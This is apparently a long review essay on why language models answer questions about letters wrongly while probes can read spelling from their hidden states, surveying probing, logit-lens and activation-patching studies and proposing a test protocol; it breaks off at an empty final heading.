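Some researchers doubt that language models can have knowledge they fail to show. Hu and Levy discuss the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model's next-token probabilities are fixed by its parameters and the text. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities a model gives to ordinary sentences can contain information that it fails to use when asked a question. Errors about letters support their reply, because the same parameters produce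 both the right spelling and the wrong answer. Katzir's argument does hold for one question in one exact wording, which is a reason to test several wordings.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea of task demands from research on children. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure, such as understanding a complicated question. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that more demanding tests generally lowered the scores of small models more than those of large ones. In *EXECUTE*, the Llama scores fit this pattern but the Gemma scores don't. The larger Llama model did much better than the smaller one on letter presence but hardly better on spelling.

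Hu and Frank treated producing an answer as more demanding than choosing between given options. With letters, models show the opposite pattern, spelling whole words correctly but getting yes-or-no questions wrong. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues with the same reversal, and suggest that its wrong options may have been deliberately hard to reject. That explanation doesn't apply when a model is asked whether "hello" contains an "a", because the wrong answer isn't designed to be hard to reject.

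Later studies suggest also checking whether the question format affects the answers and whether the model understands the task. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on nine tasks in three languages and found that turning questions into a yes-or-no format significantly changed the answers. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examined a memory test in which models must recall the item a set number of steps back. The weakest model did poorly because it had not understood the task, not because its memory was limited. For letters, the word-in-sentence questions are a useful check. Gemma 2 9B got 99.7% of them right, so it could evidently handle the form of the question.

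*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) warns that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability if there is a better explanation for the failure. But that explanation needs evidence too. Any failure could be blamed on a question being too demanding, so someone has to show that the model succeeds on a less demanding version.

### A test that could settle it

The following protocol would deal with most of these problems.

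1. For each letter of the alphabet, choose 40 words that contain it and 40 that don't, matched for length and for how common they are. This gives 2,080 questions. Balancing each letter separately matters because a model could otherwise score above chance by saying yes to "e" and no to "q" without considering the word.

2. Have the model spell the same words in separate conversations, so that no spelling is in view when it answers a question. Accept any separator between the letters, and work out which answers each spelling implies.

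3. Ask each question in several ways. Besides "Does this word contain an 'a'?", ask whether the word is free of the letter, so that "no" becomes the right answer when the letter is present. Also show two words and ask which one contains the letter, in both orders, which removes any preference for yes. If the assumptions behind $d'$ hold, the invented model with a $d'$ of 2.49 should choose correctly about 96% of the time.

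4. Include questions of the same form about words in sentences, to check that the model understands what it has to do.

5. Add invented words, whose answers the model can't have memorized. Tokenizers will usually split them into more pieces than common words, so compare them with real words that have the same number of tokens.

6. Report what simple guessing would score on the same questions. Always saying yes earns 50% here. In counting tests such as CharBench, the figure to beat is the score for always giving the most common count.

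7. Run the questions once with an immediate yes or no, recording the probabilities of both, and once with written reasoning allowed. Keep the results separate, because a model that writes out the letters before answering is doing a different task.

If the model spells the words correctly and passes the word-in-sentence check, but its $d'$ stays low in every wording when it must answer at once, neither missing knowledge nor a preference for yes explains the failure well. If $d'$ is high and only $c$ is far from zero, the model is using its knowledge of the letters but says yes or no too readily. If it fails only on the invented words, its success on the real ones may come more from memory than from an ability to check a word for a letter.

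## Where does a model's knowledge of spelling come from, and where is it held?

In 2022, a team at Google found that large enough models spell almost perfectly without ever seeing the letters inside their tokens. According to the forum post *The "spelling miracle"*, the team gave the finding that name because a token's surroundings seem to reveal so little about its letters.

### Clues in ordinary text

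Some texts show a word's letters directly. People sometimes write out a word as "t h e", and alphabetical lists put words with the same first letter together. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, looked for signs of both sources in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They trained classifiers to detect letters from the embeddings of GPT-J's tokens. Letters were, if anything, slightly harder to detect in common tokens. This suggests that spelled-out words weren't the main source, because people spell out common tokens most often. The classifiers found 95.2% of letters that came first in a token and 94.5% of those that came second, a smaller gap than we should see if alphabetical lists were the main source.

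Other clues are indirect. As with "strawberry", the tokenizer splits the forms of a word in different ways. These are some of the forms of "dictionary" in GPT-J's tokenizer:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " dictionary" with a leading space | the whole word as one token |
| "dictionary" with nothing before it | d, ictionary |
| " dictionaries" with a leading space | diction, aries |
| "dictionaries" with nothing before it | d, iction, aries |
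| "dicionary", a misspelling | d, icion, ary |

Hyphenation has the same effect, since a word broken across two lines is split into different tokens. Rabe and colleagues list line breaks, plurals and misspellings among the variations a model has to handle. Inflected languages add more variations. In German, for example, the forms of "hoch" ("high") use 19 different tokens.

A model predicts text better if it treats all these forms as the same word. It could memorize each equivalence separately, such as "d" followed by "ictionary" meaning the same as " dictionary". Learning the letters is more general, because it also covers misspellings that weren't in the training data. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that this is why models learn spelling during training.

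This works only if the variation is common. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, for 466 frequent long words and their near misspellings. They estimate that each word occurs in about 213 different tokenizations on average. Capitalization alone produces about six of these, while misspellings and other variants produce most of the rest.

The researchers then tested whether more variation in how words are split into tokens leads to more knowledge of letters. Training a large model several times would have cost too much, so they used CBOW, a simple older method that learns an embedding for each token from the tokens around it. With whole words as tokens, a classifier that predicted letters from the embeddings scored 60.6, where chance is about 50. With GPT-J's tokenizer, it scored 63.2. When the researchers gave a random 5% of words an unusual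 split, such as "schema" and "tics" for "schematics", the score rose to 66.0. When they did this to half the words, it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred too rarely in their small text collection. The gains are small and CBOW is far simpler than a language model, so the experiment shows that variation can improve knowledge of spelling, but not how much it does so in a model like GPT-J.

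A word's grammatical category also helps predict some of its letters. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognizes adverbs can guess the "y" without knowing any spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald trained classifiers that received only a token's grammatical category and whether it was a name. These scored 52.3 or 61.2, depending on how the researchers obtained the categories, and did best on letters such as "s" and "y" that often appear in endings. Classifiers that received GPT-J's embeddings did much better, so grammar can't fully explain what the embeddings reveal about spelling.

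### Training on scrambled text

To separate these clues, Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small model, nanoGPT, from scratch on altered versions of the same web text. They then tested how well a classifier could tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Half the tokens did, so guessing would score 50%.

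In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with the same random string every time it appeared, so "She dreams she is dreaming" became something like "wij gkaswd wij da qwmmfans". This keeps the grammar and meaning of the sentences but breaks any link between a word's meaning and its letters. In another version, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which left gibberish. They trained the model on each version twice, once with byte-pair encoding and once with whole words as tokens. The scores are percentages.

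| Tokens | Normal text | Consistent random strings | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 66.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |
| Whole words | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When its tokens were whole words, the model learned about letters from normal text but not from gibberish, so it must have relied on links between spelling and meaning or grammar. It learned something about letters even from gibberish when it used byte-pair encoding. Because the gibberish contained no words, this knowledge can only have come from the tokenizer.

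The order of the merges explains this. If a tokenizer merges b and c before it considers c and d, it splits " abcd" into " a" and "bcd". If it merges c and d first, it produces " ab" and "cd" instead. A tokenizer that merges b with c early will therefore seldom leave a token ending in b next to one starting with c. Because which tokens appear side by side depends on the letters at their edges, a model that learns which tokens follow each other also learns some information about those letters.

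Sato and Sasano checked this with a tokenizer whose vocabulary was every combination of one to three letters, with and without a leading space. After training on gibberish, the classifier scored 62.4%. They then replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed the traces of the merges, and the score dropped to 50.1%.

English spelling rules also provide clues to a token's letters. For example, "ck" rarely starts a word and usually follows a short vowel. To measure the effect of such rules without merges, Sato and Sasano cut normal text into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The classifier scored 80.3% for pieces inside a word but 50.1%, no better than chance, for pieces at the start. Sato and Sasano explain that the first piece has no earlier piece to restrict its letters. It is still a little surprising that the model learned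 nothing from the pieces after it. With byte-pair encoding, the classifier scored 75.3% for short tokens at the start of a word.

Meaning contributes because some groups of letters go with certain meanings, as in "slip", "slide" and "slope". When the researchers prevented the classifier from relying on letter pairs from its training data, its score fell from 61.2% to between 57% and 58%. Removing endings such as "-ed" and "-ly" from the training text had a similar effect.

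With all these clues together, nanoGPT reached only 66.7%, which is far from knowing how to spell. Sato and Sasano didn't remove word lists or spelling rules from their training text, and they note that larger models may rely on other clues. Spelled-out words may matter more than Kaushal and Mahowald's results suggest, because those results concern only the embeddings. A model could learn from spelled-out words how to produce a word's letters and store that knowledge in its later layers.

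### What a probe can show

The classifiers in these studies are probes. Kaushal and Mahowald trained one for each letter of the alphabet. The probe for "a" is a small neural network $f_a$ that receives the embedding $E[t]$ of a token $t$ and estimates the probability that the token contains an "a":

$$P(\text{a in } t) = \sigma\left(f_a(E[t])\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only the probe, not the embeddings. The researchers then test the probe on tokens that were not used in training.

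A good score could mean that the embedding contains the letters, or that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are arbitrary, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

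$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), read from the hidden states of an earlier language model called ELMo. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of its inputs, got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorize nearly all the random labels might have memorized the real ones too.

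Researchers test letter probes on tokens that were not in the probes' training set, so memorizing individual tokens doesn't help. As a control, they replace the embeddings with random numbers, and the probes then score at chance. But "dog" and "dogs" have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on "dog" may get most of the letters in "dogs" right from that similarity alone. The results therefore depend on how strictly researchers keep words related to the training words out of the test set.

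Even a perfect probe shows only that a property can be read from a model's hidden states, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether models use such properties by erasing a property from the hidden states and checking whether the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used the property.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the objects' hidden states, but replacing those states with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could recover little information about the count from them.

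Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the layer. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the words in questions into single letters and found that the models' hidden states came to represent the whole words again. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the words could be read from the early layers, but erasing them from those layers onwards made the model's answers much worse. Most words could be read from the later layers, but erasing them there made little difference.

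There is some evidence that GPT-J uses the letter information in its embeddings. In a forum post, *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, two researchers, MW and JB, trained linear probes on the embeddings and then altered the embeddings to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A later post, *Mapping the semantic void*, summarizes the results for first letters. Each letter corresponds to a direction in embedding space, and the direction closest to a token's embedding gives the token's first letter with 98% success. Subtracting that direction from the embedding reliably changed GPT-J's answers. So GPT-J does use the first-letter information in its embeddings, though this doesn't show that it can use information about a token's other letters in the same way.

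### How much spelling the embeddings contain

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, tested whether a token's embedding is enough to spell the token. Their probe, SpellingBee, is a small language model that takes one embedding and generates the token's letters in order, basing each letter on the embedding and the letters generated so far. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others, counting an answer as correct only if every letter was right.

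They repeated the test under stricter conditions. First, they removed the 20 tokens most similar to each test token from the training set. Then they also removed every token with the same dictionary form as a test token, such as "diver" if "diving" was in the test. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the probe spelled correctly. The RoBERTa models learned by filling gaps in English text, and AraBERT is an Arabic model.

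| Training tokens | RoBERTa-Base | RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No related tokens removed | 27.3 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 40.9 |
| Similar tokens removed | 15.7 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| Shared dictionary forms also removed | 15.7 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Random numbers instead of embeddings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the best-known result, that embeddings are enough to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. About half of that success depended on related tokens. When Itzhak and Levy used only whole words, removing related tokens caused an even larger drop, from 43.0% to 9.6% for RoBERTa-Base.

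Still, the probe could spell some tokens without this help, and it spelled none from random numbers. The method doesn't explain the low scores either, because when Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings to contain spelling, a new probe spelled 93.5% of unseen tokens correctly. Embeddings can hold nearly complete spelling information, but ordinary training doesn't put that much there, at least not in a form this probe can read.

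Kaushal and Mahowald's probe predicts whether a token contains a given letter, so it is the closest match to the letter-presence questions that models get wrong. They put all words with the same dictionary form in the same set, either training or test. For GPT-J, they report an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 93.7.

That number is probably too high. Sato and Sasano noticed that it matches the result for the letter "z" alone, and that the average over all letters is lower. In Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown, rare letters such as "q" and "z" score above 93, while the vowels "a", "e", "o" and "u" score between 83 and 86.

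Sato and Sasano repeated the test and got 88.0% for GPT-J. They also found that token length had inflated the scores. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do better than chance just by estimating a token's length. With tokens of matched length, GPT-J's score was 84.0% and GPT-2's was 75.5%. Letters are also harder for a probe to detect in longer tokens. nanoGPT's score fell from 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

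Corrected for guessing, the probe's 84.0% becomes 68%. By the same measure, the much newer Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B reached only 30% and 36% on the letter-presence questions in *EXECUTE*. The comparison is loose because the models and words differ, and the probe was trained on exactly this task. But it suggests that a model's embeddings can contain more information about a word's letters than the model's answers show.

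### Letters that emerge during spelling

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) traced information about letters through every layer of four models as they spelled words. They chose LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B because smaller models had not spelled well enough in early trials.

The test words were single tokens made up of a leading space and at least five lowercase letters. A word split into two tokens, such as "token" and "s", would have revealed its last letter. The number of test words ranged from 6,130 for Amber, which has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, to 47,833 for Gemma. Some were fragments such as "somew" and "immedi".

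Each prompt contained three spelled-out examples ("hello", "world" and "orange") and then the token to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without a mistake, but Amber only 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy declined with each letter but stayed above 70% up to the fifth. A token's total length made little difference.

Hiraoka and Inui first looked for the letters in the embeddings. For each of the first five positions in a token, they trained a separate probe to pick one of 26 letters. Linear probes failed at this, so the researchers used small neural networks. For LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen, these probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but did worse with each later position. The accuracy of the models' own spelling declined much more slowly, so the probes fell further behind at later positions.

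In Amber, the probe had trouble even with the first letter, which Amber itself almost always spelled correctly. The knowledge must therefore be somewhere else in the model. The later layers may work like a lookup table, where the embedding only identifies the token and the layers supply the letters they learned for it in training. A probe can't find this kind of knowledge in the embeddings, because it is tested on tokens that weren't in its own training data.

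The researchers then applied the same kind of probe to every layer. To test the third letter of "token", they gave the model the examples followed by "token : t o". The probe had to use the hidden state at the "o" to predict the letter the model was about to produce, "k".

In LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen, the probes identified the next letter fairly well in the early layers, then did worse before improving sharply. Hiraoka and Inui call this sharp rise the "breakthrough". In LLaMA3-8B, it came about 45% of the way from the embeddings to the last layer. Amber's rise was smaller. In the last layers, the probes identified almost every letter that the models spelled correctly. The breakthrough came at about the same depth with slashes instead of spaces between the letters.

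The first of two further analyses that help explain the rise concerns attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier positions in the text. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled was strongest at the same layer as the breakthrough. Amber was again the exception. This suggests that the model draws on that token at that layer to find the next letter, although the matching layers don't prove it.

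In the other analysis, Hiraoka and Inui looked for the neurons, the individual units inside the layers, that contribute most to producing the right letter. These were concentrated in the middle layers and near the end. They then switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position in LLaMA3-8B. Spelling got slightly worse for the first two letters and much worse from the third letter on. Unlike the probes, this test changed the model's behaviour, so it is evidence that LLaMA3 uses these neurons to spell.

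### Why this is not a stored list

It would be easy to conclude that the middle and later layers contain the word's full spelling, and that a letter-presence question merely fails to reach it. Hiraoka and Inui's results don't show this. If the model stored a word's letters as a list, one hidden state at the word's own position would give all of them:

$$h_{\text{word}}^{\ell} \;\rightarrow\; w_1, w_2, \dots, w_L$$

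The layer probes instead read a different hidden state for each letter, and each state yields only the letter that comes next:

$$h_{\text{after } w_1 \dots w_{N-1}}^{\ell} \;\rightarrow\; w_N$$

The model produces the "k" in "token" from an internal state that exists only once "t" and "o" are in the text. In the last layer, this state has to contain the "k", because the model computes its next token from it. Any model that spells well is therefore almost guaranteed to have a last-layer state from which the letter can be read with high accuracy. The more informative result is that the letter becomes reliably readable only about halfway through LLaMA3's layers, as the model retrieves it for immediate use.

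The letters the model has already written also help it spell. Few English words begin with "t o k e", and the model can combine that fact with even weak information about the token's spelling to choose the next letter. When a user asks whether "token" contains a "k", the model has no earlier letters to build on, and the question doesn't point to the third letter.

### How the results fit together

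Two studies of spelling in embeddings disagree less than their wording suggests, because their probes performed different tasks. Itzhak and Levy conclude that embeddings contain a surprising amount of spelling, while Hiraoka and Inui title one of their sections "Embeddings do not Know Characters".

| Study | What the probe receives | What it has to name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and Levy | the embedding and the letters written so far | every letter in order | 16.5% to 32.9% of GPT-2's test tokens |
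| Sato and Sasano | the embedding | whether a given letter is present | 84.0% for GPT-J, with chance at 50% |
| Hiraoka and Inui | the embedding | the letter in one of the first five places | over 80% for the first letter in three models, less for later ones |
| Hiraoka and Inui | the hidden state just before the next letter | that next letter | close to the model's own spelling in the last layers |

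Spelling a whole token is a strict test because every letter must be right. If a probe got each letter of an eight-letter word right 87% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would spell only about a third of such words correctly, since $0.87^8 \approx 0.33$. SpellingBee can also use the letters it has already written to predict the next one, which Hiraoka and Inui's embedding probes could not. Hiraoka and Inui also left out tokens of fewer than five letters, whose letters are the easiest to read. Both sets of results are what we would expect if embeddings contain a partial record of a token's letters that is most accurate for the first letter.

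Acharya and colleagues provide newer evidence for such a record. They used linear probes to read the hidden states of 16 models at the word's own tokens, in a sentence that mentions the word without asking about it. In every model, the probes identified the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than guesses based on simple facts such as the word's length. On average, about 70% of this advantage was already present in the embeddings. The advantage was not reliably greater in larger models.

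Acharya and colleagues kept the test words out of the probes' training data, but not the tokens that make up those words, so the probes may have scored higher by learning that words ending in a certain token end in a certain letter.

The record also seems to lack the word's length, which a full list of letters would provide. At the word's own tokens, the probes predicted length no better than a guess based on which letters the word contains. When the prompt asked for the length, the probes could read it at the position where the model was about to answer. So at least some facts about a word's letters become readable only when the model is asked about them.

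## What happens inside a model when it is asked about a letter?

Models can give wrong answers about letters that probes can read from their hidden states. To find out why, Datta and colleagues studied letter-counting questions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They concluded that the models often compute the correct count, and that a few components in the last layers then suppress it.

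Their measurements also fit another explanation, in which the models have only weak evidence about the count and default to the answer they usually give.

### Ten thousand counting questions

The researchers generated 10,000 prompts using words from WordNet and Wiktionary, two dictionary databases. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so a model that ignored the word would get about 33% right. The models tested had to answer in a single forward pass, and they did hardly better than that.

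The models' answers followed simple patterns. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to almost everything, and the Gemma models behaved similarly. LLaMA-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly over the possible counts, whatever the word. Most of the versions trained to follow instructions alternated between "1" and "2" and got around 40% right.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept answering "1" and did slightly better than the other instruction-trained models. Datta and colleagues attribute this to most letters occurring only once in a word. But on a balanced set of prompts, always answering "1" is correct exactly a third of the time. Any points above that must have come from prompts where the model gave another answer, unless the set was less balanced than the paper describes.

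The same habits could explain some of the error patterns. Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels than on consonants, and worse on letters at the start or end of a word than on letters in the middle. Vowels are more likely to occur several times in a word, and a letter at both ends occurs at least twice. A model that always answers "1" gets every repeated letter wrong, so it could show these patterns without processing the letters.

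### Where the count can be read

Datta and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each letter to read its count from the hidden states. For "p", for example, they collected 1,000 words with no p, 1,000 with one, 1,000 with two, and so on until they ran out of words. No word appeared in both the training and the test set.

The researchers compared how well probes could identify a letter's count at three places in Qwen2.5-3B. Within single tokens, the probes were right more than 90% of the time in the early layers. At the word's last token, where they had to give the count for the whole word, they were right more than 80% of the time. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80%. The researchers think the decline shows that some information is lost along the way, though counting within a short token is probably also easier than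 counting within a word.

The count was readable whether or not the model answered correctly. This is the best evidence for the claim that the models have the answer but fail to give it, though the evidence has several weaknesses.

The researchers trained each probe for a single letter. To answer a question about the p's in "apple", a model has to select the count for p rather than the count for a, l or e, which a probe trained only for p doesn't have to do. The probe's success shows that the number of p's is available, but not that the model has connected the letter in the question to the word.

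The average accuracy is also hard to compare with the models' 33%. Few words contain two q's, so the probe for q probably had only two possible answers, and guessing would be right half the time. The probes' accuracy also counts words correctly identified as lacking the letter, whereas the models were never asked a question whose answer was 0.

Word length is another problem, since a word with three e's is usually long. In their own counting test, Acharya and colleagues found that predictors given only the word's length, its set of letters and the letter in question got 67.6% right, and probes on the hidden states beat them in only 2 of 16 models. Balancing word length was not enough, because about half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about the letter "e", and a word without repeated letters can only give the answer 1.

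The researchers therefore built a stricter test, using only words with exactly two repeated letters and balancing the letters they asked about. The best guess from the word and the letter now scored 40.4%. With three worked examples in the prompt, probes at the answer position beat this in 14 of the 16 models, and the best reached about 66%. A single probe covered all letters, so the models seem to connect the letter with the word to some extent. But the signal is much weaker than the scores of 80% and more suggest, and the probes were only about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

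Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks with random labels. They argue that a probe can't have memorized the count for a word it has never seen, and that a linear probe can memorize little anyway. This reasonably answers the worry that the probe memorizes whole words, but the probe could still use shortcuts such as a word's length, or a last token like "ness" that many words share. Acharya and colleagues decline to rely on this argument, but they didn't run a random-label control either.

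### Reading an answer from every layer

To see what a model would answer at each stage, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the model and save the hidden state at the final position after each layer.
2. Take the state from one layer and rescale it in the way the model normally does before its output step.
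3. Apply the model's own output step to it, as if this had been the last layer. Every token now gets a score, called its logit, and a probability.
4. Do the same for all layers and follow how the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3" change.

In the notation used earlier, the logit of token $v$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$z_v^{\ell} = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}\left(h_n^{\ell}\right)$$

Each layer has several attention heads followed by a small network, called an MLP, that processes each position separately. The researchers took readings before the attention heads and again before the MLP, so they could tell which of the two had changed the probabilities.

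They used two measures. The logit difference compares the correct answer with the average of the two most probable wrong ones, $a$ and $b$. The probability gap compares the answer the model ends up giving with the correct one:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{correct}} - \frac{z_a + z_b}{2}, \qquad \Delta_p = P(\text{given answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

Take an invented prompt whose correct answer is "2". The model gives "1" a logit of 12.0, "2" a logit of 11.2 and "3" a logit of 9.8. If these three tokens share all the probability, they get about 64%, 29% and 7%. Then

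$$\Delta = 11.2 - \frac{12.0 + 9.8}{2} = +0.3, \qquad \Delta_p \approx 0.64 - 0.29 = 0.35$$

Datta and colleagues read a positive logit difference as a preference for the correct answer. Here the difference is positive only because "3" is so unlikely that it lowers the wrong answers' average logit. The model's top answer is still "1", by a wide margin.

### How much the last layers change

The claim of suppression rests mainly on the probability gap. These are the average amounts by which parts of the last two layers suppressed the correct answer, in per cent of probability:

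| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The effects varied a lot between prompts but mostly went in the same direction. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in the instruction-trained versions.

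The figures come from about 100 prompts that the models had answered wrongly. On these prompts, the gap must be positive after the last layer, because the model's answer is more probable than the correct one. If the gap was close to zero in earlier layers, it had to widen in later ones. This matters most for LLaMA, whose answers were nearly random. If its three probabilities merely fluctuated around a third, selecting the wrong answers would still produce a positive average gap, without any mechanism suppressing the correct answer.

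Nor does a wider gap mean that the correct answer has become less probable. In each row of this invented example, the last layers end with the same gap of 35 points:

| What the last layers do | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" (correct) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the two answers | 29% → 64% | 64% → 29% | −35 → 35 |
| Strengthen the answer that already leads | 50% → 64% | 33% → 29% | 17 → 35 |
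| Make numbers probable in the first place | 6% → 64% | 3% → 29% | 3 → 35 |

The model had the correct answer and lost it only in the top row. In the bottom row, the correct answer becomes almost ten times as probable. Something similar happens in real models. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) applied the logit lens to five models as they counted repeated words. A number became the most probable next token only after 75% to 88% of the layers.

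Datta and colleagues' figures may contain a hint of the same effect. They report that Qwen2.5-3B's last layer makes the model's habitual answer about 30% more probable, and that the two parts of that layer together account for 17% of suppression. If both figures are percentage points, and the 17 measures how much the gap between the habitual and correct answers widened, then the correct answer must also have gained about 13 points. The paper doesn't define the percentages precisely enough to be sure.

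### Swapping activations between two prompts

To find out which components affect the answer, the researchers used activation patching, which copies part of one run into another. They started from a clean prompt asking for the number of a's in "apple", where the answer is 1, and a corrupted prompt asking for the number of a's in "ada". In other pairs they changed the letter, or both the letter and the word. For each pair, they took these steps:

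1. Run the clean prompt, save the activations (the outputs of the model's internal parts), and calculate the logit difference.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and calculate the logit difference again, still counting the clean prompt's answer as correct.
3. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one position, with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the original preference this restores:

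$$\text{restored share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is +0.3 for the clean prompt, −0.7 for the corrupted one and −0.5 after the replacement, the restored share is 0.2. A negative share means the activation from the clean run moved the model away from the clean prompt's answer.

Information about the word and the letter moved to later positions from the middle layers onwards. But no layer's attention had a strong or consistent effect, and most of the restored shares were below 5%. The heads with the largest effects showed no recognizable pattern in what they attended to. The researchers suggest that the information is spread over many heads, so it reaches the end of the prompt weakly or incompletely.

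The process is clearer when the question is easier, such as asking for a word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) used patching on one such prompt in Gemma 2 2B and found that, near layer 18, information about the first letter moved from the word's token to the position where the model answers. This was a single sample prompt, but it shows that letter information can move between these positions.

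Datta and colleagues see further evidence of suppression in one attention head of Qwen2.5-3B, whose restored share was about −10% to −15%. They place the head in the last layer, but its label, L32 H4, suggests layer 32 of the model's 36.

The size of the effect also depends on how they averaged the scores. They weighted each score by its absolute value, so that many small effects would not hide a few large ones. Suppose nine scores are +2% and one is −20%. The ordinary average is −0.2%, but the weighted one is −9.6%, so a single unusual case can make a component look consistently harmful.

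The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. The researchers kept only pairs in which the clean prompt had a positive logit difference that exceeded the corrupted prompt's by more than 0.5. The patching results therefore cover prompts where the correct answer was already ahead by this measure, while the logit-lens results cover prompts the models got wrong. A prompt can belong to both groups, as the invented one above does, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

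Qwen2.5-3B nearly always outputs "1", so the selected prompts were probably mostly ones where "1" was correct. On those prompts, a head that lowers the score of the correct answer would counteract the model's tendency to output "1".

### What happens when researchers remove the late components

The most direct test would be to disable the suspected components and see whether the model starts to count correctly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* does not report such a test in its main text or appendices. Two studies have tried it on related tasks.

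Venkatesh asked models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes could recover the true count almost perfectly, but each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so they could have been detecting the prompt's length. Using the logit lens, Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to MLPs about 88% and 93% of the way through the two models.

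Venkatesh then set the output of these MLPs to zero. In a second experiment, on the larger model, Venkatesh replaced the output with its average from lists of different words. The table shows the models' answers for lists of several lengths.

| True count | 1B model, unchanged | 1B model, MLP set to zero | 3B model, MLP set to zero | 3B model, MLP replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
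| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the MLP corrected no answers and made the only correct one wrong. The logit lens suggests this is because the MLP was replacing one fixed answer with another. Before this MLP, the highest-scoring number was always 12 for lists of 8 to 15 words.

The 3B model provides the strongest evidence for suppression. When Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with an average, the model's answers rose with the true count and were never off by more than one. The model evidently had a usable count that the MLP had kept from reaching the output. However, Venkatesh tested only one prompt per condition, and setting the MLP's output to zero worked much less well.

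*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models on lists of different items. Qwen 2.5 32B often gave an even number for a list of odd length. In one comparison, it correctly counted every list of ten items but only 5% of lists of eleven. When models answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases.

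The researchers then reversed and halved the output of a late MLP. This corrected about 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors on odd lists and 25% of the 14B version's, but only 5.5% of the errors of Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Across all lists, the change corrected 84 of Qwen's answers and made 182 correct ones wrong. The MLP seems to favor certain numbers, which helps when one of them is right. It is unlikely to have the function of suppressing correct answers, since reversing it did more harm than good.

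### Suppression or a default answer?

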